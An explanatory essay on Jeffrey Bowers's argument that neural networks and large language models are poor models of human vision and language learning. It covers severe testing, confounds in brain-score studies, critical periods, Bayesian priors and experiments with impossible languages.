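# Jeffrey Bowers on large language models as models of human cognition

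## What a severe test is, and why Bowers asks for one

Jeffrey Bowers is a cognitive psychologist at the University of Bristol who studies perception, language and memory through experiments and computer models. He disputes the common view that artificial neural networks are the best current models of human vision and language. On his University of Bristol page, *Professor Jeffrey Bowers*, he attributes this view to researchers drawing causal conclusions from correlations.

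The networks in the dispute are deep neural networks (DNNs), which pass their input through many layers of simple computing units and learn the strengths of the connections between units from data. Most image classifiers are DNNs, and so are language models, which learn to predict words or pieces of words in text. A large language model (LLM) has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns from vast amounts of text. Psychologists, by contrast, build cognitive models to explain how people perceive, remember, learn, speak or decide, and these models need not be good at anything else. For example, JIM, a 1992 model of human object recognition, handles simple line drawings but cannot process photographs.

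A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some generalisations over others when the data allow several. A child and a network that learn from the same hundred labelled pictures of cats and dogs may both label the next hundred correctly, and their answers would not reveal that the child used the animals' outlines while the network used their fur.

A good score on a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing models) can be evidence for two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the model can do the task. The second is that the model is human-like, meaning that it does the task, or learned to do it, in something like the way people do. Bowers doesn't dispute the first claim. Language models now write long, working computer programs from instructions in plain English, which is enough to prove ability. But a model could produce the same program by reasoning as human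 programmers do or by a quite different process, using a memory for thousands of words where a person can keep about seven digits in mind. Better programs are therefore little evidence that models are human-like.

### Severity as an error probability

The standard that Bowers wants for the second claim comes from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. In his 2022 workshop talk, *Researchers Comparing DNNs to Brains Need to Adopt Standard Methods of Science*, Bowers adds that a model should be likely to fail an experiment only if it is wrong in some relevant way. A test that rejects true claims along with false ones does not meet this standard.

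Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) give the full argument for severe testing in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*. They argue that deep networks need severe tests more than most models do, because a network with so many free parameters can solve one task in several different ways, and nobody can tell from the parameters which one it used. When an older psychological model consists of a few equations, readers can see the mechanism in them and debate it directly. With a network they have only its behaviour, so their conclusions depend heavily on which behaviour they choose to examine.

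Mayo took up the paper in Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on her blog, and restated her minimal standard there, the weak severity requirement. Suppose the data agree with a claim, but the method was practically incapable of finding flaws in the claim even if there were some. Then the data are poor evidence for it. One can write this as an error probability. Call the claim C; the quantity to worry about is

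P(C passes the test | C is false).

Passing a test is good evidence for a claim if false claims rarely pass and true claims usually do, but it is almost no evidence if a false claim would nearly always pass. Bowers and his co-authors contend that many celebrated demonstrations of similarity between networks and people do not meet even the weak requirement, and that showing one model predicts data better than another does not help to meet it.

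Suppose a test of whether a network recognises animals by their shape, as people mostly do, counts the claim as passing if the network names at least 90 of 100 photographs correctly. In this hypothetical case, a network that uses shape would get 95% of such photographs right. One that uses the texture of fur and skin would get 93%, because in ordinary photographs animals shaped like cats also have cat fur. The claim is false for the texture network, but it would still pass about 91 times in 100. A bigger benchmark would make the problem worse, since with 1,000 photographs and the same 90% pass mark, the false claim would pass almost every time.

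The test could instead use doctored pictures that combine the outline of one animal with the skin of another, and count an answer as correct if it names the outline. If the texture network names the outline in 10% of the pictures, its chance of reaching 90 out of 100 is effectively nil, while the shape network, still at 95%, passes about 99 times in 100. The error probability falls from 0.91 to almost zero, with the same number of pictures and the same pass mark.

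*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, a review by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), describes a doctored picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, made by Geirhos and colleagues. People see a cat, but a standard network answered "elephant" with 63.9% confidence and did not have "cat" among its top three guesses. Most networks that score well at predicting brain activity also rely on texture, including CORnet-S, which its makers had described as the current best model of the relevant part of the primate visual system.

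### Same parts, different arrangement

The review also describes experiments by Hummel and Stankiewicz (1996), whose logic comes up again later with sentences. They taught people to identify a set of objects, each made of a few joined lines, and then showed them altered versions. In some versions, one line had moved from above the line it joined to below it. This barely changed the pixels but reversed one relation between the parts. In other versions, two lines had moved, which changed more pixels but left every above-and-below relation as it was. Across five experiments, people often mistook the versions with intact relations for the originals, but rarely did so when a relation had flipped.

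Malhotra, Hummel, Bowers and a colleague gave networks the equivalent task in 2021. The networks misclassified both kinds of picture as the originals, even after the researchers had trained them explicitly on such relations.

If the experimenters had shown only the pictures with intact relations, people and networks would have agreed, and the agreement could have been published as another similarity. Flipping a relation gives the claim of similarity a chance to fail. On Error Statistics, Mayo interprets the result to mean that the network tracks the parts, which are enough to get the training examples right, while people take the arrangement of the parts to define the category. She adds, while disclaiming expertise, that adjusting the network afterwards until its answers match people's would not restore the claim that both track the same thing.

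That remark bears on the last part of the severe-testing paper, where Bowers and colleagues ask why such experiments are rare and put part of the blame on peer review. They report that reviewers and editors often tell authors that a "negative" result, one that falsifies a claimed similarity, is not enough, and that a top venue will want a "solution", meaning a model that does behave like people. Mayo would rather call such results "falsifying", because a null result in ordinary statistics usually shows something much weaker. In a comment under her post, Bowers gave more examples. NeurIPS twice rejected his group's toolkit for running psychological experiments on vision networks, and ICLR rejected it once. One reviewer objected that it was still unclear how to improve the models. He had similar trouble with a critique of Centaur, a language model trained on human choices.

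These examples show that reviewers say such things, but not how far the published record leans as a result. A large group of vision modellers who answered the 2022 review doubted that the field has a bias at all, though two other commentaries came close to conceding that it does. Michael Tarr asked for "less handwringing" about what current models cannot do, and Bradley Love and Robert Mok wrote that they did not share the enthusiasm for falsifying models that everyone already knows to be wrong and incomplete. Bowers sees a little progress, because the organisers of Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour, recently held a competition for tests that make models fail.

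### Brain scores and sentences

The severe-testing paper is mainly about vision. Bowers's argument about language began in other work, in a 2020 study with Jeff Mitchell of networks that learn languages unlike any human one, and in a short section near the end of the 2022 review. He developed it at length in a 2025 *Psychological Review* article on how children learn to speak. The review criticized a study in which Caucheteux and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the brain activity of people listening to 70 minutes of short stories. The correlation between predicted and actual activity approached 0.02. The review converts this to 0.004 of the variance, but squaring 0.02 gives 0.0004. Nobody had varied the stories to test a hypothesis, so something as simple as how common the words were might have produced the match.

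Researchers now routinely cite predictions of this kind as evidence that language models process language as people do. They give the model the same text that volunteers read or hear in a scanner. They record the activity of the units in one layer of the model and combine it across the words of, say, a sentence, which gives a list of numbers for each sentence. They then use linear regression to find the weighted sum of those numbers that best reproduces the response at each spot in the brain. Finally, they apply the weights to sentences held back from the fitting and measure how well the predictions correlate with the brain recordings. That correlation, sometimes adjusted for noise, is the brain score.

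Bowers's group had already shown with pictures that such a score can be high even when the claim it is meant to support is false. They trained a network on photographs in which a small patch of pixels revealed the category, so the network could classify them without using the object. Then they measured whether the network and a macaque's visual cortex represented the same pairs of images as similar. For some placements of the patch, the network matched the cortex as well as networks trained normally on a huge collection of photographs did.

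The most thorough work of this kind on language comes from researchers unconnected with Bowers. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the most cited study in the area, by Schrimpf and colleagues (2021). That study compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings and found that GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, accounted for all the explainable variance in one of them.

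The earlier researchers shuffled the sentences before holding some back for testing, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used for the fitting. This was a problem because brain recordings drift slowly, and two moments close in time resemble each other for reasons unrelated to language. To see how much this mattered, Hadidi and colleagues built a dummy model that contains no linguistic information. It gives similar numbers to sentences near each other in a passage and unrelated numbers to sentences from different passages. With shuffled data, the dummy did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three sets. It accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one set, over half in another and nearly all in the third. The error probability is no longer hypothetical, because a model that is certainly not human-like passed the test.

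When the researchers held back whole passages instead, the dummy's score fell to zero, as its construction guarantees. GPT-2 XL's score also dropped but stayed clearly above the dummy's, so a real signal remained. Part of that signal is less interesting, because simple measures such as a word's position and the rate at which words arrive did nearly as well as trained language models and explained everything that untrained ones could predict. An earlier paper, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain* (Feghhi and Hadidi, 2024), had found that sentence length, position and fixed word meanings accounted for most of the score on one dataset, and that context and sentence structure added a little more.

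Hadidi and colleagues note that many studies avoid these mistakes, and their re-analysis confirmed one of the original findings, that models that take context into account predict brain activity better than fixed word meanings do. On the other side, *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) describes extra experiments to check that brain scores are specific to models of human language. It also found that information about position matters a great deal. That finding is hard for either side to use, because word order is part of language but position is also one of the simple signals that can stand in for a language model.

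The brain-score studies mostly lack an equivalent of the flipped line, but Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) supplied one in *When word order matters*. They too work independently of Bowers. Thirty people in a scanner read 108 sentences, grouped into six families that each drew on a single small vocabulary. Within a family, the words stay largely the same while the roles change. For example, the cameraman is the subject and the director the indirect object in one sentence, and they trade places in its partner. For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured the similarity of the brain's responses and of each model's representations, then correlated the two sets of similarities.

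Over all 5,778 sentence pairs, transformers (the type of network behind current language models) did no better than a baseline that averages the meanings of the words and ignores their order. Most pairs differ in vocabulary, so even the baseline can tell them apart. Among the 918 pairs within families, the correlation with the brain was −0.204 for the baseline, −0.045 for the transformers and 0.070 for a hybrid that separately stores who acted, what they did and to whom. The transformers represented sentences with swapped roles as more alike than the brain did.

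These are small correlations from noisy data. When 502 people rated the similarity of the same sentences directly, the transformers came much closer to the hybrid, scoring 0.639 against its 0.698. The hybrid also relied on GPT-4, a large language model, to label the roles in each sentence. So a language model can work out who did what to whom, but the sentence summary extracted from a transformer can still fail to represent this as the brain does.

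### The replies

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the vision review with a large set of commentaries. Houghton, Kazanina and Sukumaran (2023) wrote one about language models, *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism*, and they begin by conceding most of Bowers's argument. They agree that language models are not detailed models of how people process language. The models make errors in different places than people do, for instance when a relative clause separates a subject from its verb, and the models that perform best are not the ones that most resemble the brain. But they argue that any working system is valuable to psycholinguists, who have no laboratory animal to study because no other animal has language.

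They see three uses for language models. A model can measure how predictable each word in a text is, and predictability is known to affect how long readers look at a word. Models can also show which parts of grammar a learner could pick up from statistics alone. The ones they discuss handle agreement over long distances but not Principle C, a near-universal restriction on when a pronoun and a name can refer to the same person. Finally, because a machine can produce fluent language, philosophers have to say what else they think thought requires. The first two uses don't depend on the claim that models are humanlike, so they would remain even if that claim failed a severe test.

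In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, their response to the commentaries, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues accept that it is useful to see what a learner can do without any language-specific mechanism. They add that the goals and constraints of learning seem wildly different for models and people, and that models depart sharply from people in controlled experiments. As an example, they cite Huang and colleagues, who found that word predictability does not explain how much trouble readers have with sentences whose structure they at first misread. Houghton and colleagues might welcome that result, since they had suggested that differences between a model's predictions and a reader's would show which structures the brain treats as special.

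Other commentators thought the failures would not last. Wichmann and colleagues (2023) pointed out that networks used to handle distorted images badly but now sometimes do better than people, and that some newer networks prefer shape to texture. They wrote that "today's limitations are often tomorrow's success stories." Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, expected the remedy to come from data and learning algorithms. Love and Mok (2023), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux*, accused Bowers of wanting to throw out capable networks in favour of toy models that reproduce a list of laboratory findings.

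Bowers and his co-authors deny that last charge, with some irritation. The review had listed four ways forward, and the first was to keep working with standard networks while changing their design and training until they match the results of psychological experiments. They reject the assumption that networks able to process photographs must be the most promising models, which they call a "faith-based prophecy". They also observe that it took controlled experiments to expose the preference for texture. The same is true of much of Wichmann's list of improvements, because somebody had to run the tests that older networks failed before anyone could build networks to pass them.

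A network that passes one test may still fail the next. The review describes networks that had learned to prefer shape and then had to learn new objects, which they could tell apart by shape or by another cue, such as the colour of one segment. The networks relied on the other cue, even when the researchers had frozen 49 of their 50 layers, whereas people relied on shape. It would take another experiment to find out whether the newer networks would do the same. Bowers and his colleagues do accept that some networks have passed. One trained without labels reproduced human illusions about how glossy a surface is, and others were sensitive to many of the features of edges and contours that people use to recognise objects. The second finding surprised Bowers's group, who repeated the experiment and got the same result.

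## Whether language models learn language as children do

Hardly anyone teaches small children grammar, yet most of them speak in complex sentences by the time they start school. Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear cannot by itself explain what they end up knowing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language*, he held that children must also bring something innate and specific to language. He calls this Universal Grammar, a set of constraints that limit which languages humans can have and so help children learn theirs quickly.

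Language models look like a counterexample, because they learn to write grammatical English although nobody builds nouns, clauses or rules for forming questions into them. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi wrote that recent advances in computing have undermined Chomsky's ideas, and that his approach to language is undergoing a "remarkable downfall". A more careful version of the inference is that if a network with no built-in grammar can learn grammar from the evidence a child gets, then that evidence is enough, and children need no innate linguistic bias.

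Bowers argues against the careful version in his *Psychological Review* article, *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks* (2025). He considers two kinds of success, one of which is learning what words refer to. Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head, at intervals, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained a network to match frames of the video with transcripts of what people were saying to him at the time. Given a word, such as "ball", and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

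The other kind of success is with syntax. Huebner and colleagues (2021) trained a small language model, BabyBERTa, on five million words of speech to children, to approximate what a child hears between the ages of one and six. In tests on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, BabyBERTa scored the correct sentence higher about as often as RoBERTa, a standard model trained on roughly 6,000 times as many words.

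### An uneven comparison

Bowers doesn't deny that the networks learned these things. He objects that the networks and the children had different evidence, tasks and equipment, so little can be inferred from the networks' success about what children need.

The models had to pick one picture out of four, or one sentence out of two, which is much easier than talking. They also learned from transcripts, which already divide speech into words, whereas an infant has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound. A transformer can consult every word of a long passage at once, but a child has a short memory and has to make sense of a sentence while hearing it. If a network needs these advantages to learn grammar, its success does not show that a child could learn it without an innate bias.

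Some of the differences favour the child, however. Unlike a model that learns only from text, children see and touch the things people talk about, and they get answers when they speak.

The largest mismatch between language models and children is in how much language they receive. Wilcox and Newport (2026), in *A promise of LLMs*, estimate that a large model receives about 30 trillion words and a person roughly 100 million, a ratio of 300,000 to one. Warstadt and Bowman put the ratio at about 1,000 to one in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (2022). The ratio grew mostly because models are now trained on more text.

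The ratio reflects how much text the model was trained on, not how much it needed to learn English grammar. Those 30 trillion words include encyclopaedias, computer code and many languages besides English, and a model may have learned English grammar long before it reached the end of them. To find out how much text a model needs, researchers have to train models on less.

BabyLM is a yearly competition to build the best language model from at most 100 million words. One of its main tests is BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The winner of the 2024 round, GPT-BERT, chose correctly in about 86% of pairs, while individual people agree with the official answers in about 89%. But parts of the test are weak. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) acknowledge in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that a program that only counts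 short sequences of words does fairly well on some of them. Wilcox and Newport conclude that BabyLM models still fall short of people, and that current designs cannot make the correct generalisations from a plausible amount of text.

Even a perfect BabyLM score would not answer most of Bowers's objection. BabyLM limits the number of words in the training data, which removes the mismatch with children in the amount of language, but the models still receive ready-made written words, choose between sentences instead of holding conversations, and have a far better memory than a toddler. They are also usually trained on the same text several times.

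### Tidying up irregular speech

These mismatches mean we can't infer how children learn from how networks do, but they don't show that children have biases that networks lack. To argue that children do, Bowers uses cases where the two seem to learn differently. He points to how easily networks learn languages unlike any human one, and also to what children do with poor input and to the critical period for language.

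Children sometimes end up with a more regular language than the one they were exposed to. Wilcox and Newport cite a study by Singleton and Newport (2004) of a deaf boy who learned American Sign Language from parents who had learned it late and used parts of its grammar inconsistently. The boy used those parts more consistently than they did. In experiments with small invented languages, young children also make unpredictable variation more regular.

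It is easy to see why a language model might not. Suppose that speakers mark the plural with one ending 70% of the time and with another 30% of the time, at random. A model trains by reducing its average surprise at the next word. If it gives the first ending probability p, that average is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = 0.7. So training rewards the model for copying the inconsistency, and a child who always used the first ending would score worse. The model could still sound regular if its users always took its likeliest word, because the first ending would then win every time. A fair experiment therefore has to settle in advance which of the model's outputs counts as its behaviour.

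Wilcox and Newport report that large language models often don't regularise in this way, but that adult learners don't either. This complicates Bowers's use of the finding, because a model that copies inconsistent input is behaving like an adult learner, though not like a child. Newport has long suggested that children may have an advantage in language because they can take in and remember less. A child who can't keep track of two endings and their frequencies would naturally use just one, and this need not involve any knowledge of grammar.

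Networks do favour regular languages. *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* describes experiments in which people, small networks and large language models learned artificial languages, and all generalised better when the languages were more systematic. The effect of such a preference can build up over generations if each learner's output becomes the next learner's input. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* cites earlier mathematical models of this process, in which the original data eventually had no influence and the learners' prior alone determined which languages survived. But the deaf boy's case involved only one generation, so the result that would count against Bowers is a single network that is trained on inconsistent language and produces consistent language.

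### A critical period by design

People who start a second language after childhood usually learn it less well than people who start early. The first language also becomes harder to lose with age. Adults who emigrate rarely forget theirs, but one study found that Korean children adopted in France, some as late as age eight, later could not recognise Korean at all. Researchers disagree about whether the brain is programmed to become less adaptable or whether learning one language well makes another harder to learn.

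The network study behind Bowers's point is *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, by Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024). They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa from scratch on English and either German or Finnish, using 600 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of each language. For some models they alternated between the two languages from the beginning, and for others they completed six passes through one language before starting the other.

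The models showed neither human pattern. Those that began English late learned it at least as well as those that had alternated between languages from the start. They also quickly forgot their first language once the researchers stopped training them on it, even when they had received eight times as much training on each language.

The researchers then made the models less adaptable. After the first language, they switched on a method called elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

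loss = (error on the second language) + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ is one of the network's parameters and θᵢ* is its value at the end of training on the first language. Fᵢ estimates how much performance in the first language depends on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes parameters that matter for German harder to change, while those that matter little can still change as the model learns English. With the penalty on, the models showed both critical-period effects, keeping much of their first language and learning the second one worse.

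Bowers takes this as a case where adding an "innate" prior makes a network more human-like. The support is weaker than it sounds, because engineers invented the penalty to stop networks forgetting, and Constantinescu and colleagues chose λ so that the models ended up equally good at both languages. Since they could adjust λ, some value was almost bound to produce the trade-off, so the match was not a severe test. They say that their results are consistent with an innate critical period but give only weak evidence for it, and that they did not compare the models' grammar with that of people who learned a language late.

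The ordinary models' failure to develop a critical period is better evidence. It refutes the strong claim that any successful statistical learner will develop one, because these models learned successfully without it. Supporters of that claim had relied on much smaller networks, which may have become less able to learn because they had little spare capacity.

### Giving a network a prior

If networks lack a bias that children have, researchers can supply one and see whether the network learns faster. McCoy and Griffiths tried this in a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*. They started from a Bayesian learner, a program that weighs possible grammars by how well they fit the data and how probable they were beforehand. The one they used builds grammars from a set of simple operations and treats grammars with fewer operations as more probable beforehand.

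Transferring that preference to a network took a second layer of training, which Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*. The procedure draws an artificial language at random, with simpler languages more likely. A copy of the network learns that language from examples and is tested on new strings. The procedure then adjusts the original network's starting parameters so that the next copy will do better, and repeats the cycle 25,000 times. The result is a network with a favourable starting point for learning a new language.

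These networks learned from small samples of 56 artificial languages about as well as the Bayesian program did, and much better than ordinary networks. McCoy and Griffiths then trained them on English and reported gains there too.

In a comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* (2025), Bowers says this would be an important result if correct, because language models with "something akin to a Universal Grammar" could serve as models of how children learn. He denies that the simulations support it. Bowers and Mitchell argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that the distilled prior does not make models much more data-efficient. Models with the prior score somewhat better after the same amount of English, but this improvement is far too small to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

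Others have questioned whether the network acquired the prior at all. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, agree that the improvement over an ordinary network is impressive but call the conclusion premature. Well and colleagues tested one of the published networks on a language whose strings have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After 1,000 examples, the longest with 16 a's, the network got a perfect score on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it correctly predicted where a string should end only up to 38 a's, and beyond that it predicted the end too early. The Bayesian program had found the rule, so it would be right at any length.

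The original procedure allowed between 6 and 15 passes through the examples of each new language. When Well and colleagues continued training beyond that, the network's error on new strings rose, a sign that it was memorising the examples. A Bayesian learner with the right prior should resist such memorising.

This is strong evidence that the network is a poor copy of the Bayesian program, but it is less clear that the network is a poor model of people. Strings with more than 38 a's make up about one in five million strings in that language, and a person judging one without counting would probably fail too.

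### Whether the missing bias is linguistic

The linguists Futrell and Mahowald have given the fullest defence of studying language models despite such differences. They concede that models need orders of magnitude more data than children and learn along a different path, and they say that models cannot replace linguistic theory. They want to use them as model systems, working examples of a language learner that researchers can open up and alter in ways they can't with a child. In slides for a talk, Futrell (2026) cites Bowers's review of vision for the point that networks don't capture all of visual cognition, but replies that they still helped explain how the brain detects edges.

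They expect models to be informative partly because of what they call the contravariance principle. A problem that imposes many competing demands has few solutions, so a brain and a network that both solve it will probably resemble each other in some respects. Two systems that solve a simple problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, may have little in common because there are many ways to solve it. Wilcox and Newport sympathise with the principle but doubt that it applies here, because learning from 30 trillion words may be a different problem from learning from 100 million.

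Futrell and Mahowald's argument about bias doesn't depend on that principle. Very large networks have room to memorise all their training data, yet they still generalise well, often better than smaller ones. This conflicts with linguists' older reasoning that a learner free to consider any grammar would memorise its data or settle on an absurd rule, so most grammars must be ruled out beforehand. Futrell and Mahowald explain the networks' success by a soft bias, meaning that a network can represent almost anything but its training favours simple solutions. They cite a study by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained networks on English-like text in which every verb stood right next to its subject, so the verb could equally have been agreeing with its subject or with the nearest noun. When later given "the key to the cabinets", the networks preferred "is" to "are", as people do.

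So a learner needs some bias, but that bias need not be a list of forbidden grammars. In their 2026 response to commentators, Futrell and Mahowald say that language models are no argument against innate biases, and that some soft biases may well be both innate and specific to language. They also warn against treating the models of 2026 as the limit of what such research can reveal. Better learning algorithms, or training that includes sights and sounds, might narrow the data gap without any built-in grammar.

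Bowers could accept much of this. The disagreement is over the last step of his argument, where he goes from saying that networks lack biases that children have to saying that those biases include the innate *linguistic* priors in the full title of his article. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, but it gives little support to the second, because a transformer lacks many things that a child has and most of them are not grammar.

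His own examples illustrate the problem. The penalty that produced a critical period contains no linguistic information and would protect a network's knowledge of chess just as well. Constantinescu and colleagues point out that some innate accounts of the human critical period are equally general, such as the pruning of unused connections between brain cells, which happens in other mammals too. Regularising may come from limited memory. The data gap shows that children learn efficiently but doesn't explain why.

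Evidence for a linguistic bias would require a comparison in which building in grammar helped and building in something more general did not. Futrell and Mahowald review attempts to build in grammar, for example with networks that process sentences as trees of phrases. These networks generalised in more human-like ways and needed somewhat less data, but they remained far from closing the gap. This leaves Universal Grammar without a working demonstration, though the failure isn't decisive because the researchers may have built in the wrong structure.

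The dispute over McCoy and Griffiths is awkward for Bowers for the same reason. If their network acquired something like a Universal Grammar and still needed nearly as much English as before, then that prior does not explain why children learn quickly. If it acquired no such thing, the experiment is not evidence for or against Universal Grammar. Bowers likens the prior to Universal Grammar, while Futrell and Mahowald list it among biases towards "domain-general compositional reasoning". The prior is a preference for short definitions built from simple operations, which could be either. One way to find out would be to train the same network on melodies or dance steps. If the prior helped as much with those as with sentences, it would be hard to call it a grammar.

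## Impossible languages as a test

Researchers usually test whether a model can learn what a child can. Bowers has also looked for things that a model learns easily but a child supposedly could not. An impossible language is an artificial one that breaks rules all human languages seem to obey. For example, it might always put its word for "not" after the third word of a sentence. Human grammars work with phrases, and linguists know of none that counts words in this way. Chomsky wrote in 1991 that anyone who knows something about Universal Grammar can design languages "unattainable by the language faculty" (quoted in Chemla and Nefdt, *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, 2024).

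Impossible languages could provide a severe test of the claim that a model learns under the same constraints as people. A model without those constraints should learn an impossible language as easily as a real one, and that result would refute the claim. But the test works only if people have trouble learning the impossible language. The language also must not be harder for every kind of learner, because then a model quite unlike a person would struggle with it too.

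Researchers make these languages by altering real text. Here is what three common alterations do to two six-word sentences:

| Language | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| English | our dog chases every black cat | her son reads many long books |
| Reversed | cat black every chases dog our | books long many reads son her |
| Randomly shuffled | black our cat chases every dog | reads books her long son many |
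| Deterministically shuffled | black dog cat our every chases | long son books her many reads |

A model can master the reversed language by learning English plus one rule. The random shuffle gives every sentence a new order, so a model can learn which words occur together but nothing about their order. In the deterministic shuffle, all sentences of the same length follow the same scrambled order (for six words, the fifth word comes first, then the second, sixth, first, fourth and third). Each sentence length has its own order, which the model has to learn separately.

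### The experiment Chomsky cited

Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier words. They trained it on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia or on one of three altered versions. Each altered version placed a marker at a random point in the sentence and changed what followed. One reversed the remaining words, so that "our dog chases every black cat" might become "our dog [marker] cat black every chases". Another repeated a single word 23 times before the sentence resumed. The third replaced every word after the marker with a different one, using a fixed but random dictionary.

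The researchers then gave the network the beginnings of sentences and checked whether it preferred the correct form of the verb, such as "barks" or "bark". It was right 79.3% of the time in both ordinary English and the partly reversed language, 73.2% with the repeated words, and 75.6% with the replaced vocabulary. None of the differences was statistically significant, but for the repeated words, with only a few training runs to average and a standard error of 4.6 points, even a drop of ten points might have gone undetected. The reversal result is more convincing because the scores were the same and less variable.

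In 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that ChatGPT and similar programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", and linked the claim to this paper. The paper gives that claim only limited support. It tested an LSTM, whereas ChatGPT is a transformer, and it measured one grammatical skill at the end of training, which doesn't show how quickly the network learned it.

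### A larger experiment

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, set out to test the claim properly. Futrell and Mahowald were among the co-authors. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on altered versions of the BabyLM competition's text, with five runs for each of twelve impossible languages and three controls. They measured perplexity on new sentences as training went on. If H is the model's average surprise at each token, in bits, then

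perplexity = 2^H, where H = average of −log₂ p(token | preceding tokens).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by three deterministic shuffles and then by languages that shuffled tokens only within short stretches. Shorter stretches gave lower perplexity, and unaltered English had the lowest of all. The reversed languages were much closer in perplexity to their control, English with a marker inserted but nothing reversed. GPT-2 learned one of them, modelled on Mitchell and Bowers's partial reversal, slightly better than full reversal.

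The remaining languages involved counting. A marker, S for singular or P for plural, replaced the verb's ending and appeared four words or four tokens after the verb. "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". In the control, the marker came straight after "clean". The control again had the lowest perplexity, though Kallini and colleagues describe the differences as "quite minimal". The difference was clearer in a test that looked only at the markers. GPT-2 did learn to count, but throughout training it predicted the markers better when they were next to the verb.

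They suggest that GPT-2 has a bias towards information locality, meaning that it learns more easily when words that help predict each other are close together. Human languages tend to have this property, perhaps because people also process sentences word by word. One of their languages does not quite fit this explanation. It puts all the even-numbered tokens of a sentence before all the odd-numbered ones, which separates every pair of neighbours, yet its perplexity was among the closest to English.

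The linguist Tim Hunter thinks the counting experiment missed the point of linguists' original claim, which is that when related words stand apart, human languages determine their positions by phrase structure and never by counting. The experiment compared a counting rule with a rule that puts a marker next to the verb. In *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones* (2025), Hunter proposes a fairer comparison, with a language that puts the marker after the verb's object. "He cleans the bookshelf with glee" would become "He clean the bookshelf S with glee" under the phrase rule and "He clean the bookshelf with glee S" under the counting rule. Both rules move the marker away from the verb, so a preference for nearby words would no longer give the human-like rule such an obvious advantage. Hunter doesn't predict which rule a model would learn better.

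### More languages, less agreement

Yang and colleagues extended the work to other languages in *Anything Goes?* (2025) and concluded that models share some human learning biases but not all. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) also reports that models learn natural languages better than impossible ones. But Ziv, Lan, Chemla and Katzir found that models learned several impossible languages well, including partly reversed ones. Luo, Ramscar and Love found that language models did equally well on scientific text whether it ran forwards or backwards.

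In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler difference. Languages that put the verb before its object usually have prepositions, as English does, while those that put the verb last usually have postpositions, which follow the noun. The researchers broke five such regularities, one at a time, in English and Japanese. The altered languages are implausible but not impossible, since a few real languages have such combinations. Across training, perplexity was significantly lower for the real language in six of ten comparisons. When models chose between the right and wrong word order for the language they had learned, those trained on the real language did better in all ten. Most of the gaps were small, and models eventually learned the altered languages too. Some of the difference may come from mistakes by the software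 that rearranged the sentences.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) challenge Kallini's result most directly, in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including Danish and Hebrew, and on six altered versions of each. If GPT-2 were biased towards human languages, perplexity should have been lower for the real language in most of the 54 comparisons. It was lower in 28, about the number expected by chance (p = 0.892), and many pairs of learning curves almost coincided. When the alteration reversed whole sentences, the real language had lower perplexity in only two of nine cases. The choice of language mattered more than the alteration. Russian and Italian, for instance, were harder for GPT-2 than every altered version of the other seven.

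It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Ziv and colleagues used Wikipedia instead of BabyLM, divided text into tokens differently and left out a warm-up phase at the start of training. Their reported computing time also suggests that they trained each model only once. They admit that such choices could have changed the results, but argue that a sound measure of how easily a model learns a language shouldn't be so sensitive to them. That objection is fair, but it also applies to their own curves.

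### Why the hard languages may not count

In their 2026 commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Bowers and Mitchell argue that models learn many impossible languages about as easily as real ones. The languages that are hard for models to learn are either random or more complex than English, so the difficulty doesn't suggest a human-like bias. They conclude that the studies of impossible languages falsify language models as models of human language learning.

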